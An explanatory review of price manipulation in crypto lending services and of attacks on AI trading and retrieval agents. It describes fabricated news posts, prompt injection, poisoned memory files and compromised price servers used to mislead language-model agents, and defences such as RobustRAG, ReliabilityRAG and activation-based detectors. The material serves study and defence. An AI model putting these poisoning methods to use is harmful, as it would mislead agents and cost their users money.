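Coinspeaker's *US CFTC Charges Mango Markets Exploiter Eisenberg with Manipulation and Deception* reports that Eisenberg's team later returned over $67 million. He called the scheme a legal trading strategy, but the US Department of Justice's *Man Convicted For $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme* reports that a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024.

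DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that in 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. On the fraud charge, he found that Mango had no terms of service and that nothing at trial showed it required borrowers to promise repayment. Mango's software had also measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg hadn't made a false statement about it.

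Prosecutors appealed in December 2025, arguing that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. The appeal still appears to be pending. Whatever its outcome, anyone who lends through an automated system would be unwise to rely on the courts to recover the money, and should at least publish terms that require repayment.

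### Moonwell's four pricing failures

Moonwell had another pricing failure in February 2026, but nobody manipulated the market. It involved cbETH, a token worth slightly more than one ETH. The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base* recounts that a governance vote had enabled a new component for reading Chainlink prices. The correct calculation was

price of cbETH in dollars = (cbETH price in ETH) × (ETH price in dollars)

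but Moonwell's system left out the second factor. It read the exchange rate of about 1.12 ETH as $1.12, when cbETH was worth roughly $2,200.

When a loan grows too large for its collateral, lending services let anyone repay some of it and take collateral worth slightly more in return, which is called liquidation. With cbETH priced at $1.12, borrowers who had deposited it seemed to have almost no collateral, and liquidators took about 1,096 cbETH. Those tokens were worth about $1,200 at the wrong price and $2.4 million at the right one. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt, or loans it couldn't recover.

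Contributors noticed within four minutes and cut the limits on cbETH to almost nothing, but correcting the price calculation took a five-day vote and timelock, a delay that protects DAOs from malicious proposals.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* partly confirms the reports of AI-assisted code, saying that an AI tool wrote at least some of the faulty changes. A security auditor first blamed Claude Opus 4.6 but later softened his criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. He still faulted Moonwell for not testing the code rigorously enough. That seems fair, since a test checking whether one cbETH cost more than $100 would have caught the error. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the AI tool had relied on a false or outdated document.

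Three months earlier, in November 2025, a feed itself had malfunctioned. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that a Chainlink feed valued one wrsETH, another token based on ETH, at about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. Within 30 seconds, an attacker was borrowing against the overvalued token.

Moonwell suffered a deliberate price manipulation on 27 August 2026. The attacker pushed up the price of MAMO, a token with a total market value of about $6 million and daily trading of about $1.2 million, and borrowed cbBTC, a token tied to bitcoin, and other assets. The Defiant found that MAMO's highest price on one exchange pool that day was roughly 47 times its lowest. Two security firms put the loss at about $8.7 million, according to The Block's *Moonwell investigates lending market issue on Base* (2026).

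Anmol (2026) writes in *Moonwell $8.7M mMAMO Exchange Rate Inflation Exploit (Explained)* that the attacker also sent MAMO directly to Moonwell's contract instead of depositing it in the normal way. Moonwell gives depositors receipts called mMAMO, and the extra tokens made each receipt count for more MAMO. The direct transfer also bypassed the supply cap, which applied only to ordinary deposits. The attacker's collateral was therefore inflated in both quantity and price, so an accurate price alone might not have prevented the whole loss.

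| Date | Why the price was wrong | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Feeds were below exchange prices | Bad debt that reserves of about $1.7 million could cover |
| November 2025 | A feed reported an absurd value | About $3.7 million in bad debt |
| February 2026 | Moonwell's system left out a multiplication | $1.78 million in bad debt |
| August 2026 | An attacker pushed up the market price | About $8.7 million taken |

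The October entry relies on a Moonwell proposal published by Goverland, a governance website. Only the August loss required someone to move a market price. In the other three cases, people profited from errors they had found. The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Limiting how much a service lends against tokens that few people trade makes manipulation less profitable, but it wouldn't have corrected the price of cbETH. A time average wouldn't have corrected it either, because the result would still have been in the wrong units.

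### Auto.gov's learning agent

Moonwell's members had to decide whether to accept MAMO as collateral and how much to lend against it. A token's collateral factor is the share of its value that users can borrow, 75% in the ETH example. On Aave, a much larger lending service, Xu and colleagues found that such settings often stayed the same while markets changed considerably. In 2021, members spent three weeks discussing a proposal to raise a similar limit, then rejected it.

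Auto.gov was an early test of whether a learning agent could adjust these settings faster, including when someone was manipulating prices. The agent isn't a language model. It is a neural network that receives numbers, such as prices and the amounts in each lending pool, and estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. It can raise, lower or keep the collateral factor of each token. Its reward is the change in the service's net position:

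N = F + B − S − D

where F is the cash in a pool, B is what borrowers owe it, S is what it owes depositors and D is its bad debt.

The simulated service had three tokens: WETH (a form of ETH), the stablecoin USDC and an invented volatile token, TKN. One simulated user represented the whole market. At random moments, this user attacked the service by raising the price of TKN 200-fold, depositing all available TKN and borrowing as much WETH and USDC as possible. Xu and colleagues compared the agent with a service that faced the same prices and attacks but kept every collateral factor at 0.8.

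Training took about 21 minutes on a laptop. In early rounds, the agent changed the settings almost at random and did worse than the fixed service, but it did better in the trained rounds that Xu and colleagues present. It also set lower collateral factors when trained with attacks than without them, and usually ended with the lowest factor on TKN.

This is weak evidence that the agent can withstand manipulation. Xu and colleagues chose each trained round from the top quarter of rounds with positive scores, so its result isn't typical. The fixed service was also easy to beat, because few human managers would lend 80% against a highly volatile token.

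The simulated attack was also so large that lowering the collateral factor to a moderate level would hardly have limited the theft. The user started with 20,000 TKN, worth 20,000 WETH. After a 200-fold price rise, that would count as 4 million WETH, so even a collateral factor of 1% would allow loans worth 40,000 WETH, more than the 30,000 the other two pools started with between them. It's therefore unclear how much of the agent's advantage came from resisting attacks.

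The agent also didn't have to identify false prices. It learned to lend more cautiously because attacks occasionally happened in training. Those attacks were timed at random, whereas a real attacker would wait until the collateral factor was high.

### When a language model reads the price

A language model can use information that a simple lending contract doesn't. If ETH jumps from $2,000 to $8,000, a model might compare the new price with the earlier one, look for news or ask a person before lending. But it may simply accept the new price, just as many models accept planted documents. An attacker could add a false explanation for the jump, such as a takeover announcement, which would not affect a contract. Researchers have tested trading agents with false prices and news about company shares, but those tests don't involve exchange pools.

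A flash loan is usually repaid before a language model reads the price, so an attacker would need money from another source to keep the pool distorted for at least a few seconds, and would risk losing some of it to other traders. This gives the agent an advantage over a contract that pays out immediately, but the advantage is much smaller if the attacker can choose when the agent checks the price, for instance by applying for a loan. It disappears if the agent only approves the loan and a contract calculates the amount, because the contract may read the price inside the attacker's transaction.

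Language models can also make a units error like Moonwell's. If a tool returns "1.12" without a unit, the model has to infer whether the price is in dollars or ETH. It might recognize that $1.12 is far too low for cbETH, but it would have less basis for rejecting the same price for an unfamiliar token.

Romandini and colleagues describe components in ElizaOS, an agent software framework, that score a proposed transaction's risk from the token's performance and market conditions, and block the transaction if the score is too poor. This could stop an agent from buying a collapsing token. But an attacker who pushes up a token's price also improves its apparent performance, so the manipulation that misleads the agent could also help the transaction pass the check.

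None of the accounts of Mango Markets or Moonwell describes an AI agent that lost money by relying on a manipulated on-chain price. In those cases, software with fixed rules accepted the prices. Such a loss may have gone unrecognised elsewhere, as may losses from deprecated documentation.

The August attack did affect users of an AI product. MAMO is the token of Mamo, an AI-powered finance app that places some of its users' deposits in Moonwell. Mamo said nobody had compromised its contracts, but that users might be unable to withdraw USDC until Moonwell had enough funds again. Its users were exposed because their money was in a service that accepted the inflated price, whether or not Mamo's AI read that price.

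## Fabricated news and data fed to trading agents

False news can move a market without anyone manipulating a price directly. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested whether a stranger's post could mislead a language model that trades shares. The question has become practical, as more than 150,000 customers of the US broker Robinhood have opened accounts for AI agents since May, according to the company (Robinhood, 2026).

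### One false post in the news feed

The agent in the main experiment is a 130-line program that prompts GPT-4o-mini for one decision at a time. The model receives a stock's price, technical indicators (statistics about recent prices), the current position and some news. It outputs buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

The attacker can only post text in public. They don't know the agent's model or instructions, can't break into a news agency and have no money to trade with. The researchers put the false text straight into the feed, so the results don't measure how likely a real feed is to pick up the post.

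For each of 15 US stocks, the study recorded the agent's normal decision, then added a false text and ran the agent ten times. An attack counted as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares, even if the attacker wanted a different change. In 150 repeat runs without false text, the decision never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results. Including the follow-up tests, the study covers about 10,000 decisions.

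| Text added to the feed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| False fact, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Fake panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Claim that several sources agree | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators | 52.5% |
| Vague claim about market mood | 50.7% |
| All fabricated information | 61.7% |
| Prompt injection | 13.8% |

Prompt injection did poorly because it instructed the agent to abandon its trading rules, which the agent usually followed. A false report doesn't conflict with those rules, because they include trading on news. Two false reports of about 30 words, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief who resigned over inflated revenue, changed the agent's decision for every stock in every run.

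The comparison makes the fabricated news look slightly more effective relative to prompt injection than it was. One of the four kinds of prompt injection tried to misuse tools, which this agent didn't have, and without it the average for prompt injection rises to 16.2%. The texts with selected indicators also contained an instruction to consider nothing else. But neither point comes close to accounting for the difference.

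### Named sources and urgent wording

Wang and Saxena then reworded some of the most successful texts. When they removed mentions of a source, such as federal investigators, from the report of the arrest, the success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Removing words that made the news sound urgent, such as "breaking", had the same effect. Presenting the claim as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. They conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility and does not verify the claim.

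This finding rests on very little data, with only one stock per text and five runs per wording. Some of the edits also changed the substance of the text. One phrase classed as a source was a mention of a trading halt, which would be evidence in its own right, and a report without "this morning" might be old news. A careful human would also give less weight to an undated, unsourced report.

Urgent wording and references to investigators are still a poor guide to whether a report is real. Anyone can write them, and genuine breaking news contains them too, so a filter that blocked reports with both would also block the reports a trader most needs.

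The agent did check which company a report was about. Reports that named one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time, so an attacker has to write a separate post for each stock. The attack still succeeded every time when the false report was mixed in with as many as 240 other headlines, but those headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the claim. In the database experiments, the passages that weakened planted texts gave the correct answer.

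### What the agent was about to do

The same text could succeed or fail depending on what the agent already planned to do. Fake indicators changed 91% of decisions on the ten stocks that the agent would otherwise have left alone, but only 12% on the five it was about to buy. Favourable fake indicators can give the agent a reason to buy, but they add nothing when the real indicators already favour buying. False facts, such as an arrest, changed 69% of decisions on the first group and 100% on the second, because an arrest is also a good reason to cancel a purchase.

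The two groups contain different stocks on a single date, so other differences between the companies may contribute. Microsoft was in the group the agent would have left alone, but its 34% success rate was the lowest of all 15 stocks.

In a separate test, the attacks never changed the decision of an agent that already owned the stock. The agent was going to sell anyway, so bad news could not change its decision, and the result doesn't show that it resisted the attacks. A false report of strong earnings succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 22% for one of weak earnings. An agent that owns no shares can buy on good news, but bad news often leaves its decision unchanged because it has nothing to sell.

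### Larger models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena repeated five strong attacks on five stocks with two larger models.

| Model | All five attacks | False facts | Fake indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% | 60% |

GPT-4o could compare the fake indicators with the real ones in its context, but nothing there contradicted the arrest. GPT-5 resisted false facts better than GPT-4o but was more easily misled by fake indicators. Each model was tested on only 25 combinations of attack and stock, so their overall scores are effectively equal.

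In most of the tests, a label marked the false text as adversarial, which made some models look safer than they were. When the researchers removed the label and put the text first in the feed, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 46% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 34% to 60% on GPT-4o-mini. It hardly changed on GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where it was already about 70%.

When the attack was tested on teams of agents, its success rate varied with how the team was organized. With peer debate, three analysts exchanged views for two rounds before a trader decided, and the attack succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 75% for a single agent in this test. With hierarchical aggregation, three analysts worked separately and another agent combined their reports for the trader, and the success rate fell to 9%. With a simple chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader, it was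 28%.

The false story reached an intermediate report in every run of all three designs. In the debate design, the analysts came to agree on the story, and the trader acted on what looked like a consensus. The aggregator gave the trader a hedged summary, and the trader usually did not act on it.

A team that ignored all surprising news would also score well, so the 9% figure needs another test. Wang and Saxena found that the hierarchical team traded as often as the single agent under normal conditions, but that was on only one stock in eight. They didn't test whether it would act on news of a real arrest.

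### How far the 62% figure goes

Any change in the agent's decision counts as a success, but counting only changes to the action the attacker intended would lower the rate only modestly. In a test with 22 kinds of false event, the decision changed in 543 of 990 runs (55%), and in 474 of those (48% of all runs) it changed to the intended action. In most of the rest, the agent cancelled a planned purchase because of bad news, which an attacker might also welcome. The main test has no such breakdown.

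An attack that changes a trading agent's decisions doesn't necessarily lose the victim money. In a two-month simulation on past prices with a $10,000 account, repeated false good news left the victim $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, because the shares were rising. Repeated false bad news cost the victim $309. Each false report made the agent commit about $16,000, including borrowed money, but an attacker would need their own capital to profit from those trades.

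The agent's small model, GPT-4o-mini, is a bigger limitation. Wang and Saxena argue that people who trade on news will choose cheap, fast models because news loses its value within minutes. That is plausible for some traders, but GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the study didn't test the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The agent also had no tools, so it couldn't look for a second report of the arrest. The security agents that Park and colleagues tested rejected some planted claims when they could check them, and a trading agent with a search tool might do the same.

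### TradeTrap's attacks on each component

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, measured investment returns over a month instead of evaluating single decisions. They gave two agents $5,000 each and replayed October's prices for about 100 large US companies. The adaptive agent chose its own tools as it went, while the procedural agent followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and trading. Each attack altered one part of the system.

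| What the attack altered | Adaptive agent's return | Procedural agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% with fake news |
| The agent's own instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Memory of past trades | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Reported holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The fake news described invented crises and breakthroughs, but the prices were real. The adaptive agent earned 7.81% without any news and less with the fake news. At one point it had 77% of its portfolio in a single stock.

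The procedural agent was steadier, with at most 19% in one stock, partly because it invested only about a quarter of its money. Yan and colleagues describe its return as close to normal, but they report no run with genuine news for comparison. In the other tests, the agent earned about 1% without an attack.

Reversing the agent's own instructions did far more damage than prompt injection did in the news study. After the reversal, the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47. But the attacker also had far more access, and could rewrite the instructions directly rather than having to override them through the news feed.

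The memory attack added invented trades to the file where the agent kept its positions, much as the ElizaOS attack added invented conversations. The agent then based new decisions on the invented trades.

The last row doesn't prove that the procedural agent is more fragile, because the two agents received opposite falsehoods and nobody tested them with the falsehoods swapped. The adaptive agent received a false report that it owned none of a certain stock, so it kept buying. The stock rose, and the agent made more money than usual while taking more risk. The procedural agent received a report that it always owned some shares, so it kept selling shares it didn't have and lost heavily as the market rose.

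In another test, the attacker controlled the server that supplied the adaptive agent with prices and social media posts. On 22 October, the server reported that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100, and the agent bought both. The next day it reported prices of about $521 and $258, and the agent sold everything, citing doubts on social media that the recovery would last. A day later, the agent still treated the Apple shares as part of its portfolio.

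The agent had compared two kinds of evidence, as a careful investor should, but one server supplied both, so their agreement was no evidence that either was true. In a manipulated exchange pool, by contrast, the false price comes from a real trade that other people can see.

These results cover one month and leave out trading costs, and Yan and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Some of the loss attributed to fake news, about $316 on a $5,000 account, could be chance, but the 61% loss is too large to dismiss as chance.

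### FARSIGHT's review of trading agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a month before their news study, Wang and Saxena (2026) introduced FARSIGHT, a checklist for rating how well trading agents withstand attacks and market shocks. They applied it to 15 academic designs. None both tracked the provenance of its news and confirmed it with a second source. Seven described no protection against false sources, and six of the other eight relied on methods such as voting, ranking or debate. Debate gave almost no protection in the news study.

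A paper can leave out a safeguard that the working system has, so the researchers also examined the code of the seven designs for which it was available. None enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. None could send orders to a broker either, so these are research prototypes, and commercial products may have better controls.

In a test of newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each held 300 shares and received an invented headline about a regulator's investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all their shares.

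The headline named no source, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that removing a source cut success to zero. The models, the wording and the agent's position all differed, so the importance of credibility cues probably varies a lot between setups.

The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 that had cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. Luna was much more careful with a fake 2013 tweet about the White House and a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, holding its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually because the news needed confirmation.

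Gemini's answers to the White House tweet suggest that some apparent scepticism comes from having seen the hoax in training. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. An attacker would write a new hoax, which would not be in any model's training data.

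### One headline in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Each agent owned 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes and sold as often as the real models had. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, at a rate of

shares bought per second = 80 · (100 − price)

Suppose an ordinary investor sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 per second. Buyers take 80 shares per second for each dollar the price is below the stock's value, so they absorb these sales at a discount of $2.50. If 400 agents together sell the same number of shares within four minutes, or about 500 per second, buyers would need a discount of $6.25. The simulated fall was even larger, averaging about 9.6%, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and the market became more sensitive as volatility rose.

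The researchers defined a crash as a fall of at least 5%. After the fake headline, 100 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 2% of runs, and 200 crashed it in 92%. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used.

Agents could also worsen a fall that began elsewhere. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, after the headline and after a large sale by another investor.

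| Safeguards | Fake headline | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Confirmation from a second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and limits together | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the language model. The limits capped each position and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Together, the halt and limits prevented every headline crash and removed the agents' contribution to the other fall. But the halt also stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per hour when nothing was wrong, and Gemini agents 2.4 times.

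The action a limit triggers matters a great deal. When agents automatically sold at a 3% loss instead of stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, as each wave of sales triggered the next. The trading pause that US exchanges use never started in 300 headline runs, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which fell along with the price as the orders arrived.

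Checking the fake headline against a second source worked perfectly, partly because the researchers assumed that no second source would confirm it. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

### Evidence from real markets

The simulation shows that a crash is possible under stated assumptions, but it doesn't estimate how likely one is. Its agents all own the same stock, see the news at the same time and decide at the same intervals. When Wang and Saxena let the intervals vary between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did in 97%. The number of agents needed grows with the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough, which is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood has reported. The owners of those accounts would all have to own the same stock and use agents that react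 alike.

The hoaxes of 2000 and 2013 moved real prices, but both happened before language models traded. These studies report no comparable crash caused by language-model agents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, found no study that had applied standard measures of herding (traders copying one another or moving together) to agents in live markets. It also cites experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information.

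Agents that act alike don't always make markets less stable. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which prices moved closer to fair value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models recognised when the price was too high or too low and traded to correct it. In the FARSIGHT market, the agents received a false reason to sell. A shared reaction can correct a price or distort it, depending on whether the information is right.

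Real trading agents may have more in common than their owners realise. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that users of Robinhood's new built-in agents can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers own different stocks and give different instructions, so their agents won't necessarily make the same trades. But mixing models offered little protection in the simulation, where 200 agents divided among three models still crashed the market in 92% of headline runs.

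## Cross-checking sources and limiting what an agent can do

Checking each headline against a second source prevented headline-driven crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, but real sources often repeat each other's errors. An agent therefore needs a way to combine several sources that may be wrong, and limits on what it can do when the combined answer is still wrong.

### Answering from each passage separately

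A standard system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can change how the model reads the rest. The CorruptRAG attack does this by describing the other passages' answer as outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. This approach, called isolate-then-aggregate, limits each planted passage to corrupting one of the separate answers.

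With multiple-choice questions, the system can simply count votes. Suppose the attacker planted m of the retrieved passages. Among the honest passages, meaning those the attacker didn't write, h vote for the right answer and r for the most popular wrong one. The attacker does best by giving all m votes to that rival, which then has r + m. The right answer is therefore certain to win if

h > r + m, or equivalently h − r > m

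If three of ten passages are planted, seven honest votes remain. If those split 6 to 1 for the right answer, the attacker can raise the rival answer only to 4 votes, and the right answer wins. If they split 4 to 3, the rival can reach 6 and win. A 5 to 2 split allows a tie, so the condition does not guarantee that the right answer wins.

Honest passages can still be wrong, often because they are outdated. If four of the seven honest passages gave a contract address that had since been replaced, the old address would beat the new one even without an attack. Rare facts are also a problem, because when only one genuine page gives the current address, h is 1 and a single planted passage removes the guarantee.

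If all ten passages are planted, h is 0 and no way of counting can recover the right answer. In the PoisonedRAG experiments on Natural Questions, nearly all the retrieved texts were planted.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model answer again from those keywords alone. Each keyword counts only once per answer, so repeating it within a planted passage doesn't raise its count. By default, a keyword must appear in either a fifth of the answers other than "I don't know" or three of them, whichever is fewer. With ten such answers the threshold is two, but with five it is only one, so a single planted passage could add a keyword.

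### What RobustRAG guarantees

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on the top ten Google results for each question, with one planted passage. They calculated certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system would answer correctly whatever the attacker wrote in that passage. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the keyword version with Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 38%. Without an attack, its accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for the undefended system.

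The certified figure is a minimum, and real attacks did less damage. RobustRAG cut the success rate of planted falsehoods from 80% to 15% and raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 72%. When Xiang and colleagues planted five of the ten passages, certified accuracy fell to zero. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as the undefended system.

Later tests found a larger loss of accuracy when there was no attack. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop from 64% to 56% on RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, and *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 73% to 57% on HotpotQA. Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two passages, which makes them harder for a model that sees one passage at a time. Agents face similar questions, for instance when one page gives a fee and another lists the accounts that pay it.

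### Successors that filter passages

ReliabilityRAG also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses those answers only to choose which passages to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then gives the main model the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, so the model can still combine facts from different passages. If two groups are equally large, the system uses the one with higher-ranked passages.

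The table shows accuracy on RealtimeQA with ten passages, one of which contained a planted instruction in the attack tests.

| Model and defence | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 64% | 49% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 77% | 49% | 64% |
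| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG did best under attack and lost almost no performance without one. Its main mathematical guarantee holds only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction. Its preference for high-ranked passages makes more sense for web search, where search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation, than for a private database that ranks by similarity, where attackers can write planted texts to rank first. Recency re-ranking has the same weakness when an attacker can choose a text's date.

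*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of passages instead. The system forms all 56 possible groups of three from eight passages and converts each group into a vector. It then looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the vectors, and uses the group at its centre. The method's guarantee requires most groups to contain no planted passage. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are, so the guarantee no longer holds. A simple vote could withstand three planted passages out of eight if the other five agreed.

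Tan and colleagues tested a poisoning rate of 20%, which is 1.6 passages out of eight, so the guarantee may not have covered every test. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate with Mistral-7B still fell from 46% to 1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 62%. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded only 3% of the time, but the system answered just 37% of questions correctly, which shows that a defence can block the attacker's answer without giving the right one.

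RAGSentinel measures how each passage changes the internal state of a second, smaller model. It removes what the changes have in common and finds their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It then discards passages whose changes are far from that point. When Llama-3.1-8B answered HotpotQA questions with one planted passage out of ten, RAGSentinel reduced the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 51% to 6%.

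That protection lowered accuracy without an attack from 76% to 61%. But with Mistral-7B on MS-MARCO, accuracy stayed at 82%, so operators would have to measure the loss on their own systems. RAGSentinel also needs most of the retrieved passages to be genuine. When five of ten passages were planted, Mistral-7B's accuracy on Natural Questions was only 31%.

Quan and colleagues also tried attacks by someone who knew how the defence worked, and these succeeded only slightly more often. But they assumed the attacker couldn't query the second model. Their default second model, BGE-M3, is free to download, so an attacker who guessed that the operator used it could test planted passages against it.

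### Medians over price feeds

Prices are easier to combine than sentences. If three feeds report $1,995, $2,005 and $8,000 for one ETH, the mean is $4,000 but the median, the middle value, is $2,005. Raising the false price to $8 million would raise the mean to about $2.7 million and leave the median unchanged.

If at most f of 2f + 1 feeds are wrong, the median is either correct or lies between two correct prices. The median and the f values above it make f + 1 values, so at least one of them is correct. The same is true of the median and the f values below it. Three feeds can therefore tolerate one bad price, and five can tolerate two.

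A median protects against a few bad feeds, and a time average against brief distortions. Neither would have protected Mango Markets, where Eisenberg bought the token on all three exchanges that supplied its price. A median also fails if most feeds are out of date. If ETH falls to $1,200 and two of three feeds still report $2,000, the median is $2,000. The software should discard old prices before taking the median, and stop lending if too few remain.

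### When sources share an origin

Counting sources works best when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three sources each err 10% of the time, and always give the same wrong answer when they do. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Now suppose that half the time all three copy a single origin, which also errs 10% of the time. The chance of a wrong majority becomes

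0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.064

or 6.4%. Adding two more sources would cut the first figure to 0.9% but the second only to 5.4%. However many sources the agent adds, the second figure can't fall below 5%, because half the time they all repeat one origin.

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many copies were outside those 200,000 articles. In a labelled sample, most matches were news agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner.

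Search products cite such copies as if they were separate sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* that 85 of 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao cited several pages with the same origin. All 256 answers had passed an accuracy check, but the repeated citations made those 85 look better supported than they were.

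Metales and colleagues also tested whether copies make models more likely to accept a claim. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not draw on their training data. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
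| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. Nothing in the reports showed which claims were false, so accepting a false one was not in itself a mistake. The two small models erred by becoming more confident after reading the same report three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note well, but it still accepted 36% of the claims when the note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story.

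Instructions also helped only partly in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), where telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened the effect of repetition but did not remove it. Removing copies before the model sees them is more reliable. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. When phi4 saw only one report from each group of copies, its acceptance of false claims fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. It also accepted slightly fewer true claims.

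The hardest part of cross-checking is detecting which articles are copies. Comparing wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checks whether a report names anyone or anything new, caught most of the language-model rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source. An attacker who controls several sites can also publish a different story on each, all with the same false conclusion.

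A system that records where each claim came from can check whether sources that agree are independent, rather than guess. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that refuses to treat agreement as confirmation when the sources share an upstream origin. It refused correctly in all eight control tests, which covered shared origins and other problems, such as too few independent sources. The tests show that the rule works when the origin is known, but many web pages don't state where their claims came from.

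### Detecting a poisoned answer inside the model

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the numbers its network produces as it processes text. The researchers collected activations from correct answers based on accurate passages and from false answers based on planted ones. Their detector compares a new answer's activations with labelled examples and gives the answer the label of the closest match.

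Across five models and three sets of questions, the detector caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7% of correct ones. It worked about as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted. The models were small and are now old; the largest was Llama2-13B.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are poisoned, and the detector catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 110 alarms, of which about 10 would be real. That many false alarms may be acceptable for checks before a large payment, but probably not for checks on every question a customer asks.

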